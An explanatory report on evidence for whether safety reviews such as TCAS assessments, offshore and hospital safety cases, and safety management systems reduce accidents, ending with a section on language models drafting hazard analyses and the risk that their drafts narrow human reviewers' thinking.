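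The research organisation MITRE assessed TCAS before it became compulsory, in *System safety study of minimum TCAS II* (1984) and a 1985 study of flying in cloud. Its analysts predicted that TCAS would greatly reduce the risk of collision, but recognised that it would occasionally cause one. In an early simulator experiment, pilots new to TCAS were able to respond within the time the designers allowed.

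Engineers later combined a fault tree with a simulation. The fault tree covers events before an encounter, such as a transponder failing to report altitude. The simulation then follows the two aircraft second by second. Engineers run each encounter once with TCAS and once without, then count how often the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio is the probability of such a close pass with TCAS divided by the probability without it. Computers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory could simulate a million encounters in about three and a half hours.

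In simulated European airspace, TCAS made a collision about 50 times less likely when both crews followed their advisories (a risk ratio of about 0.02). When one crew did not respond, TCAS made a collision only about four times less likely (a risk ratio of 0.23). The protection therefore depended largely on the assumption that both crews would respond.

An average compliance rate can hide this problem. Londner and Moss warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (2017) that simulations can underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond. Suppose both crews comply in 90% of all encounters and one crew fails to respond in the rest. The average risk ratio would be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.23 ≈ 0.04. If both crews complied only half the time when a controller had just given them a conflicting instruction, the ratio in those encounters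 would be about 0.13, three times as high.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the only air traffic controller on duty was moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning of the conflict and the telephone system through which a neighbouring centre tried to reach him.

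The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Each crew had followed its training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision, while DHL's procedures put TCAS first. The manufacturer's guide for pilots described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller had priority. One of the safety assumptions that the FAA lists as behind the accident is that crews would not manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory.

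TCAS could reverse its advisories if the situation got worse. A reversal could have saved both aircraft, since the Tupolev was already descending and the DHL crew had been following TCAS. According to Kuchar and Drumm, the Tupolev's TCAS was responsible for triggering the reversal, but its software calculated the aircraft's future position as if it were climbing as advised, even though it was descending. The resulting separation looked safe until the last few seconds, so no reversal happened.

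Giving the Boeing's unit responsibility would probably not have helped. The software allowed a reversal only when the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically, and these two stayed closer than that throughout. The designers had added this condition to prevent reversals just as two aircraft passed through the same altitude.

The same assumption about the crew therefore undermined both the original advisory and the safeguard that might have corrected it. An analyst who put "crew disobeys advisory" and "TCAS fails to reverse" under an AND gate and multiplied their separate probabilities would have seriously underestimated the chance of both happening, because the crew's disobedience made the failure to reverse much more likely.

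A similar incident 17 months earlier had shown the danger. In January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend towards another airliner. The 747's crew followed the controller instead of TCAS. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but the last-second manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators recommended that operators always comply with TCAS advisories, but did not send this recommendation to ICAO until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

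### Comparing the assumption with what pilots did

After the Überlingen accident, researchers looked for similar events in Europe. They found ten, including Überlingen, in which a crew flew against a TCAS advisory, TCAS did not reverse the advisory, and the aircraft collided or nearly collided.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory monitored the airspace around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. When TCAS issued an advisory to climb, only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the wrong direction.

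Pilots near Boston often keep clear of other aircraft by sight, so some of those who ignored an advisory could see the other aircraft and had good reason to think they would not collide. The 87% figure is therefore not the share of encounters that were dangerous. But a pilot can misjudge the situation or watch the wrong aircraft. The simulator experiment had shown that pilots could respond in time, but not that they would when they had other information and thought the advisory was unnecessary.

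European researchers proposed two changes to TCAS. It would check whether the aircraft was following its advisory, and it would no longer need 100 feet of vertical separation before reversing an advisory. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory then simulated encounters in which one crew disobeyed its advisory. Of the encounters that the changes affected, separation increased in 92%, a near-collision was prevented in 22%, and one was caused in 2%.

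The changes became part of TCAS version 7.1. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) explains that this version also addressed cases in which pilots responded the wrong way to the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust".

Crews still disobeyed TCAS after its software was changed. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller's instructions, according to *Final report of near-miss (Bern) June 2011*.

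### How much did TCAS help, and how much did the review?

Kuchar and Drumm estimate that Europe would have about one mid-air collision every three years without the collision-avoidance system TCAS. At that rate, the 46 accidents needed to detect a halving in collisions would take 138 years to accumulate. The worldwide rate of mid-air collisions fell about tenfold between 1970 and the mid-2000s, but TCAS entered airline service only in 1990, and air traffic control also improved.

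Estimates of the benefit do not fully agree. Before the software change, the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL estimated that the reversal problem alone would cause a collision in Europe about every four years. If a collision would happen every three years without TCAS, then TCAS was preventing at most a quarter of collisions, far fewer than the simulated risk ratios suggest. The two estimates came from different methods, and at least one is probably far off. TCAS very likely prevents collisions, but precise estimates of how many deserve little confidence.

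It is even harder to say how much of the benefit came from reviewing TCAS before release. Congress required TCAS because of earlier collisions. The technology itself gave pilots a warning they would not otherwise have had, and better training can make them more likely to follow it. The original reviews helped engineers estimate the risks but did not correct an assumption that contributed to 71 deaths.

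The case for the review of version 7.1 is stronger. Reversals can also bring aircraft closer together, so a change that seemed sensible after Überlingen could have caused more collisions than it prevented. Engineers tested for this in simulations before airlines installed the new software. Their result still depended on assumptions about how pilots behave, but by then they could compare those assumptions with recordings of real pilots.

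The Rolls-Royce case comes closer to a comparison between real aircraft, although it covers only one pair of systems. Engineers changed a Rolls-Royce engine control system after an extra STPA, and a similar system without that analysis later failed in service.

### Safety management systems

A design assessment usually has an end date, whereas a safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's continuing programme for finding hazards, reducing risks and checking whether its precautions work. An SMS normally includes incident investigations, audits and named people responsible for safety. Australia has required airlines to have one since 2009.

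Matthew Thomas reviewed the evidence for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012). Of the 2,009 articles he found, 37 were relevant, and only three of those concerned aviation. Nineteen of the 37 used objective measures, such as injuries or observed behaviour, and the other 18 relied on what people said about safety in their own organisations.

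Fifteen of the 19 studies with objective measures concerned everyday workplace safety, and most of them found benefits from at least some parts of a safety management system. The other four dealt with rare major accidents, and their results were inconsistent. In one, scores from a standard safety audit predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. Another found no real relationship between everyday safety and rare catastrophes, so an airline that reduces injuries among its baggage handlers has not necessarily made a crash less likely.

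The only randomised trial among the 37 studies did not measure whether safety improved. Many of the others asked each manager to rate both their SMS and their organisation's safety. An optimistic manager might rate both highly, which would make the SMS look effective even if it did nothing.

According to the review's opening summary, an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents" in high-risk industries. According to the more cautious discussion section, even the latest research could not adequately answer the question. The discussion's conclusion fits the evidence better, at least for airline crashes.

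Thomas also considers the argument that some precautions, like parachutes, do not need a randomised trial. This is persuasive for investigating accidents, because an organisation can hardly correct a cause it does not know about. It is less persuasive for an entire SMS. Australian rail regulations listed 29 components, and Thomas warns that time spent on the less useful ones could take attention away from those that matter. Darby (2013), in *SMS Under the Microscope*, suggests that any improvement may come simply from a new programme getting everyone to think about safety.

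IATA reports that in 2025, airlines that had passed its operational safety audit had 0.98 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 2.55 for airlines not on its register. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the airlines differ in other ways. An airline that seeks an audit may already have better management and newer aircraft. Location may also explain part of the gap, since African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights, compared with 0.16 for those in North Asia. A more informative study would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit and compare them with similar airlines that had not yet been audited.

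An organisation can also have an SMS without using it well. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that, after the collision, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide accepted criticism that it had not been operating its SMS properly. A study that recorded only whether a company had an SMS would have counted Skyguide as having one.

In 2024, the FAA extended its requirement for a safety management system (SMS) from airlines to companies that both design and manufacture certified aircraft, engines or propellers. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers after the 737 MAX crashes. The change is too recent, and fatal accidents are too rare, to tell from accident rates whether it works. But a manufacturer with a working SMS should be checking its safety assumptions against what happens in service, which takes much less data. Lincoln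 Laboratory needed only about 190 days of monitoring around Boston to find that most pilots were not responding to the collision-avoidance system TCAS as its designers had assumed.

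## Have such reviews reduced accidents in other high-hazard fields?

Ordinary workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to compare ways of preventing them. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 such studies. In 16 of them, researchers randomly assigned who would receive a safety measure. Another 30 compared accidents before and after a change, using places that had not made the change as a comparison group. The other 54 relied on repeated measurements over time.

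These designs can be used to grade the evidence from other fields. A randomised trial is the strongest, because chance alone decides which group gets the measure. A falling trend with no comparison group is much weaker, because anything else that changed in the same years could have caused the fall. Surveys and predicted risks are weaker still, because they do not count accidents.

Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering changes prevented more injuries than other approaches, particularly when they worked whether or not anyone chose to use them. Training did little by itself. Laws and enforcement helped, but less. A design reviewer could reasonably cite this when asking for a machine guard instead of a warning sign. But the finding does not show that a formal review makes a company more likely to install a guard, or that measures against cuts and falls also prevent explosions.

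### Offshore oil: a falling trend with many possible causes

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Fuel leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, Britain made regulations in 1992 that require a safety case for every offshore installation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, must accept the case before the installation can operate.

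HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compares the risks that companies calculated for 13 installations before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These were predictions, and HSE said it could not separate the effect of the regulations from other influences. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* nevertheless described the result as a 70% reduction in risk "through the safety case regime".

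Much else changed after Piper Alpha. A 1989 law required emergency valves on pipelines, and responsibility for offshore safety moved from the energy ministry to HSE. According to Oil & Gas Journal, the industry spent £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on Cullen's recommendations, about 80% of it on equipment. In interviews for HSE's evaluation, managers at nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Managers at ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence.

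Britain has not had another platform disaster on this scale. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) records four deaths on installations in the ten years to 2021, none of them in a fire or explosion. The figures exclude deaths on helicopter flights to and from the platforms.

The absence of a disaster is hard to weigh as evidence. In the 24 years from 1965 to 1988, two accidents on British installations killed ten or more people: the collapse of the Sea Gem drilling rig in 1965 and Piper Alpha. At that rate, we would expect two or three more in the 33 years from 1993 to 2025, and the chance of none would be about 6%. But Parliament acted because of Piper Alpha, so counting it biases the earlier rate upward. Without it, the chance of no such accident rises to 25%.

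Oil and gas leaks are more common than disasters and can lead to them. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, analysed leaks from 1995 to 2011. After allowing for the age, type, location and water depth of the installations, they found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They credit the companies and the regulator, in line with the principles of the safety case.

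All of those years came after the regulations, so the analysis has no earlier period to compare them with. The timing of the fall also fits the regulations poorly. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, the leak rate stayed within about 10% of its 1995 level until 2005, then dropped to about 40% below it by 2008. By 2005, installations had been operating under accepted safety cases for roughly a decade. (The same model puts 2011 at almost five times the 1995 level. This looks like a problem with the data, because HSE recorded only 105 leaks in the whole of 2012.)

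A campaign against leaks fits the timing better. WiredGov's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* describes a joint effort by HSE and the industry, with inspectors concentrating on the worst installations. According to a summary published by FABIG, a group of fire and explosion engineers, HSE aimed to cut major and significant leaks from 113 in 2001/02 to 60 in 2007/08. The oil price may also have had an influence, since companies may cut maintenance when it is low. When Acheampong and colleagues added it to their model, the downward trend in leaks was no longer statistically significant. The price rose during much of the same period, so the model could not easily separate its effect from the trend.

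HSE recorded 67 leaks per million barrels of daily production in both 2012 and 2021, but 28 of the 91 leaks in 2021 were reportable only under European rules that did not apply in 2012. Without those 28, the 2021 rate is about 46. Major and significant leaks fell more sharply, from 47 to 16, and their rate per barrel produced fell by about 60%.

The latest counts come from HSE's quarterly reports, which use data that the agency has not yet validated. HSE's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) shows 27 significant leaks in 2024, 19 in 2025 and no major ones in either year. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists a major leak of 500 kg of hydraulic oil in February 2026 on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. Severity ratings depend partly on judgement. HSE (2025) noted that some gas leaks in 2024 received a lower severity class because of where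 they happened or how likely they were to escalate.

Other countries provide a rough comparison. *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* (Vinnem, 2023) reports dramatic improvements in both Britain and Norway. Norway's last fatal major accident on an installation was in 1985. Among companies in the international producers' association, the rate of fatal occupational accidents fell tenfold between 2004 and 2021. These improvements elsewhere are evidence against giving Britain's particular form of hazard review most of the credit. They don't show that hazard reviews are useless, because Norway has its own rules on risk analysis.

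### Chemical plants: better evidence for a wider programme

The United States has required hazard analysis at many chemical plants since 1992. Under a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), plants with large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals must use a method such as HAZOP, FMEA or a fault tree, and update the analysis every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a similar rule in 1996 to protect people living nearby.

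Plants under the EPA rule reported about 150 accidents a year from 2004 to 2013 and about 100 a year from 2016 to 2020. As with the offshore leaks, this trend has no comparison group, and it begins years after the rules took effect. Plants also leave the programme when they close or stop using the listed chemicals, which lowers the count without making the remaining plants safer.

Better evidence comes from Responsible Care, a voluntary safety scheme in the chemical industry. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) compared American plants whose owners had joined with plants whose owners had not, and estimated that joining reduced accidents by 69%. Safer companies may be more likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a statistical method to allow for this, but such methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. The scheme also covered much more than hazard analysis,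 including training and emergency planning, so the reviews may account for only part of the reduction.

The American rules also have gaps. In 2002, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, examined 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions. More than half involved chemicals that the OSHA and EPA rules did not cover. Even a required analysis can be inadequate. In 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while a faulty instrument showed the level falling, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The refinery had analysed that unit's hazards, but the board judged the analyses poor.

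### Nuclear power: how many accidents have there been?

Nuclear engineers use fault trees and related methods to predict how often a reactor's core will be seriously damaged. A 1975 US government study of two plants estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now operated for a total of about 20,000 years, so at that rate we would expect about one such accident. The table shows how the comparison between predicted and actual accidents changes with the method of counting.

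| What to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | About 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | About 1 in 10,000 | 26% |

People who count reactors conclude that the prediction was much too optimistic, but the 0.4% in the first row assumes that the five meltdowns were independent, and a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. Counting accidents avoids this problem, but it treats Fukushima as one event even though three reactors melted, which could reasonably matter to people living nearby. Some people leave out Chernobyl, arguing that its Soviet design had little in common with the two American plants in the study. Others would add several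 partial meltdowns at early reactors, which would make the record look worse.

The prediction is also open to dispute. Analysts often estimate the risk from equipment failures and human errors inside the plant separately from the risk of earthquakes and floods. A low estimate for internal causes is consistent with Fukushima, but it misleads readers about the total risk if they don't know that it excludes earthquakes and floods.

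None of this evidence shows whether the assessments prevented accidents. American reactors have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melting, but the true rate could still be as high as one core melt per 1,300 reactor-years, at the 95% confidence level. Operator training and control rooms also improved over the same period, and those changes could also explain any drop in accidents.

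The evidence that the assessments changed plants is more direct. In 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and operators reported several hundred improvements they had made or were considering. This is good reason to think the exercise was useful, but an assessment helps only if somebody acts on it. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major contributors to risk, and four years later that combination caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

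### Health care: hazards that the teams could not fix

Nine hospital sites in Britain made the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the steps in caring for a particular group of patients. The pathways included prescribing on emergency wards and recognising sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2023), Liberati, Martin and colleagues conducted 143 interviews with staff and managers and analysed the teams' 13 safety cases.

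The teams found hazards they had not recognised before. They mapped each step and learned what their colleagues actually did, which surprised some people who had worked in the same hospital for years. A typical safety case listed 22 hazards, and one listed 99. The teams fixed some of them, especially those caused by poor communication or unclear responsibilities. They also hoped the safety cases would persuade senior managers to provide more support.

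None of the 13 documents contained a clear, well-supported claim that its pathway was safe. Liberati and colleagues found that the teams were much better at describing hazards than at showing how far they had reduced them. No team explicitly discussed whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable, the usual test for a safety case in Britain. The team that found 99 hazards said its pathway was still not reliable enough and needed a radical redesign.

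Part of the problem was that nurses and doctors were doing work that other industries give to safety engineers. Many hazards also had causes outside their control, such as staff shortages and computer systems that could not exchange data. Teams often resorted to training and new procedures, which Dyreborg and colleagues found weak on their own. Senior managers could not always help either, because the money to fix a predicted hazard was also needed for hazards that had already hurt patients. One manager compared this to a council that waits for a death before paying for a pedestrian crossing.

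This is detailed evidence about how people use safety cases, but weak evidence about whether patients became safer. Some teams claimed improvements that statistical analysis did not support, and the data were too poor for Liberati and colleagues to measure the effect on safety. The hospitals also had no outside regulator, so the results might differ where a regulator could reject a safety case.

Medical AI has a regulator, at least when a company sells it as a device. Researchers writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

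So the review before release let through some faults that emerged quickly in use. It may also have stopped many others, but a count of recalls cannot show this because it leaves out devices that companies improved or abandoned during the review. Recalls also range from minor software corrections to the removal of dangerous products. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know what the reviewers changed and what would have happened without the review.

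### How a review can create confidence without information

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which was meant to find this kind of hazard, for the Ministry of Defence.

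The safety case covered the part of the aircraft where the fire started but rated a fuel leak there as improbable, even though Nimrods leaked fuel regularly. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that. When BAE Systems handed over its analysis, more than 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% had no risk classification. The ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted the work without checking it properly.

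A review provides information only if it could have come out differently. Suppose people are 80% sure that a system is safe, and a review approves 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. After an approval, they should be 81% sure, so they have learned almost nothing. If the review approved only 30% of unsafe systems, an approval should raise their confidence to 93%. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so a manager who sees only the certificate may be equally confident either way.

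False confidence can do harm if it displaces other precautions. Someone worried about an ageing aircraft might inspect its fuel pipes more often, but a completed safety case gives them a reason not to. In HSE's offshore evaluation, 72% of workers said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. They would probably have said the same about bad safety cases, so their confidence is reassuring only if the safety cases are good.

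The hospital documents were probably more useful than the Nimrod safety case because they were less reassuring. A manager who reads that a pathway has 99 ways to fail knows that something needs to change. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, looked at six British industries and reached a similar view. They suggest that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe, and they warn that the approach can become a box-ticking exercise.

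### The dispute over the missing evidence

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Most of it comes from interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They ask whether the time and money would do more good elsewhere, such as in following detailed technical standards, but they do not conclude that safety cases fail. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because Habli has spent years developing safety case methods.

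*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) argues more broadly that safety researchers keep elaborating their theories but rarely test whether applying them makes anyone safer. It says that two decades of academic work on safety cases produced "a near-total absence of evaluation", and that Leveson's theory of accidents, on which STPA rests, had hardly changed since 2004. The comparisons of hazard lists by Sulaman and colleagues and by Thomas and Van Houdt partly answer this criticism, but they measure which hazards analysts find, not how many accidents follow.

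Regulators have not produced a good estimate of how many accidents safety cases prevent. When HSE reviewed the 2015 version of the offshore safety case rules, it relied on evidence that the European Commission had already collected, to avoid the cost of new research. That is understandable for a single review, but there was still no good estimate three decades after Piper Alpha.

Defenders of the reviews can reply that nobody can run a trial because meltdowns and platform explosions are too rare, as crashes are in aviation, and no regulator would let half of the platforms operate without an assessment. They can also argue that finding and fixing a hazard is evidence of a benefit, even without accident data. If engineers discover that a single fire would disable both of a reactor's cooling systems and then separate the cables, the plant is safer.

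That argument holds for the separated cables, but it is a weaker defence of a whole programme of reviews. The engineers might have found the problem anyway during an ordinary inspection. They may also have spent months on hazards that would never have hurt anyone, while missing a more serious one. The benefits can also be uneven. If the predictions for HSE's 13 installations were right, three of them accounted for 2.3 of the 2.8 lives saved each year.

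Because accidents are rare, Rae and colleagues suggest studying the work itself. Researchers could watch engineers carry out a review, record which decisions it changed, and ask the engineers what they would have done without it. Habli and colleagues similarly want to compare competing explanations of how a safety case affects people's behaviour. For example, writing the argument might help engineers understand their system better, or it might encourage them to look only for evidence that the system is safe. Either could be true in some companies, and observers could find signs of both without waiting for an accident.

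In health care, a trial is feasible because errors are common. A hospital group could introduce reviews a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare serious medication errors on wards that had completed a review with those on wards still waiting. Detecting a halving requires 46 events, which would take years to accumulate in world air traffic. If the waiting wards together had ten serious errors a month, they would reach 46 in about five months, though differences between wards would make a real trial somewhat longer.

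## Does it help to carry out the assessment together with an AI system?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can draft an FMEA table in minutes, while a hospital team needs days of staff time. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors promise to cut certification effort by 60% to 80% this way.

A fast AI draft isn't worth having if it leads the team to miss a hazard they would otherwise have found. The team and the AI are also a human-automation system, so automation bias can affect the assessors as well as the operators they are studying.

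### What language models do in a hazard analysis

An analyst can describe a system to a language model and ask for a list of hazards, the rows of an FMEA, or the deviations for each HAZOP guide word. *AI-assisted HAZOP*, for example, used a model to draft a HAZOP of a portable water production system, and experts on the system then reviewed the draft. In an STPA, the model can propose situations in which each command would be unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used one model to draft scenarios for each unsafe control action and a separate instance to sort them into groups.

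People can also use a model to challenge work they have already done. Several research groups have asked models for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case. If a hospital claims that nurses will answer an alarm within a minute, a defeater might be that one nurse covers two wards at night.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. FMEA was the most common subject, with 29 papers. In 38 papers, the researchers relied mainly on carefully worded prompts, and another 26 discussed using a model without fully building anything. The studies often reported that models missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, relied on unstated assumptions and proposed weak mitigations.

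Some newer tools search a company's own documents before they answer. This can give the model a manufacturer's design files and complaint records, which its training data seldom includes. But the search can't find what nobody has written down, such as the landing adviser's reliance on an assistant to type in fuel emergencies.

### How good are the results?

Most of the published figures come from models that are now well out of date. Siddique summarises several of them. Diemert and Weber found in 2023 that 64% of a model's answers in a hazard analysis contained something useful. In a 2024 study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. In a test of four models on HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. These figures measure the quality of the models' proposals, not the share of a system's hazards that the models found.

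In 2025, Martins, da Silva and colleagues came closer to measuring that share in *Improving System Safety in Aviation*. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract losses, hazards and safety constraints from descriptions of planned systems. It found 81% of the items in the reference answers, and 80% of the items it produced were correct. However, AI had generated 99 of the 134 documents in the dataset. Real documents are probably less tidy, so the model might do worse on them.

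Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, compared an AI-assisted process with the work of experts on a small manufacturing example. Its tool first writes a description of the system for people to review, then proposes hazards. The process worked better than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than a traditional workshop, but its list of hazards was less complete than the experts' own.

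The best recent test covers rating risks more than finding hazards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 1,000 cases from hazard analyses that certified engineers had done for car projects. In every case the car accelerates or pulls when it should not. The researchers told the models about this malfunction and the traffic situation, and asked them to describe what could happen and who could be hurt. The models then had to rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety class, which determines how strict the engineering requirements are.

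Most of the models were very good at naming the people at risk. They were much worse at matching the engineers' account of how the accident would unfold, where the best average was equivalent to 1.8 on a scale of 1 to 5. That comparison may be partly unfair to the models, because in one printed example the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road that isn't in the scenario printed beside it.

The models were also weak at assigning the safety class. Wu and colleagues scored them with a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect answers. The best model scored 0.26. Simple hand-written rules scored 0.17, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The rules also scored higher than 13 of the 18 in rating the driver's ability to avoid harm.

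That last rating is an assumption about the operator, the kind of judgement that went wrong on the 737 MAX. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid a collision, but the model rated the situation as very hard to control, which raised the safety class by two steps. This mistake would cost money, but rating a hazard too low would be dangerous. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning, the share of safety-relevant cases put in the class with no special safety requirements rose from 15% to 41%.

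Ratings that differ from the engineers' can still be defensible, since even experienced teams can disagree widely about risk. But the errors are large enough that a company should check a model's ratings before accepting them. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reach the same conclusion about medical devices and recommend treating every generated risk score as a proposal for an expert to review.

No one has measured what share of real hazards the strongest models of late 2026 would find. Older results are a poor guide because models have improved so quickly.

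### Four ways of dividing the work

Siddique argues that the way a team uses the AI matters more than how good the AI is. He uses formulas, not an experiment, to estimate what share of the hazards each of four arrangements would find. In his example, an analyst working alone finds 85% and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Arrangement | What happens | Estimated share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI drafts the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
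| Independent | People and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
| Clerical | People do the analysis; the AI formats it, fills in templates and checks it against standards | 84% |
| Human first | A person does the analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The surprising figure is the 68%, because a person and an AI together do worse than the person alone. Siddique attributes this to a "competence shadow" that the AI's draft casts over the reviewer's thinking. He describes four causes and gives each a number:

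- The draft sets the terms of the analysis, so the reviewer considers only 80% of the possible hazards. A draft about a care robot might concentrate on collisions and never raise the subject of dementia.
- Checking the draft takes 70% of the reviewer's effort, leaving 30% for finding what it missed.
- The reviewer doubts hazards that the AI did not mention and keeps only 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time for the analysis by 40%.

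The effects multiply. In the formulas below, h is the share of hazards that a person finds unaided (0.85) and a is the share that the AI finds (0.65). The first three causes leave the reviewer with 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 of their normal ability, and the lost time reduces this to 0.168 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10. For AI-first work with one reviewer, the formula is:

share found = a + (1 − a) × 0.10 × h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

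The reviewer keeps everything the AI got right but adds only three percentage points.

For independent work by k people and one AI, the formula is:

share found = 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − a)

Here r is how closely the participants' blind spots are related (0.3) and b is the chance that a shared blind spot hides a hazard (0.4). r × b is 0.12, so no one finds 12% of the hazards, however many people take part. With three people, the total is about 0.88.

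The danger in the clerical arrangement is that a seemingly clerical task turns out to need judgement. Siddique puts the chance of this at 3% and assumes it would affect half the hazards, which gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 0.84.

When the human goes first, the AI can add only hazards that the person missed:

share found = h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × a = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90

One factor of 0.7 accounts for the person rejecting some good suggestions, and the other for the person's list narrowing what the AI considers.

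### Checking the numbers

Siddique says that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Some of the conclusions don't hold across a wide range of values, though he says they do. If each of the four causes reduced the reviewer's ability by only a tenth, AI-first work would find 84.5% of the hazards, about the same as the person alone.

The paper also misstates how good the AI would have to be for AI-first work to match one unaided analyst. It gives a threshold of 74% of hazards found, but its own formula gives about 84%. With an AI that finds 74%, AI-first work would find only 76% in total, well short of the unaided analyst's 85%. The correct threshold strengthens the case against AI-first work, but a company that relied on the published one could approve an AI that made its analyses worse.

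The 88% for independent work assumes three analysts, who would find 87.8% without any AI under the same formula, so the AI adds less than a fifth of a percentage point. The 68% for AI-first work assumes one reviewer. With three reviewers it rises to 73%, so the extra people explain some, but not most, of the gap between the two arrangements.

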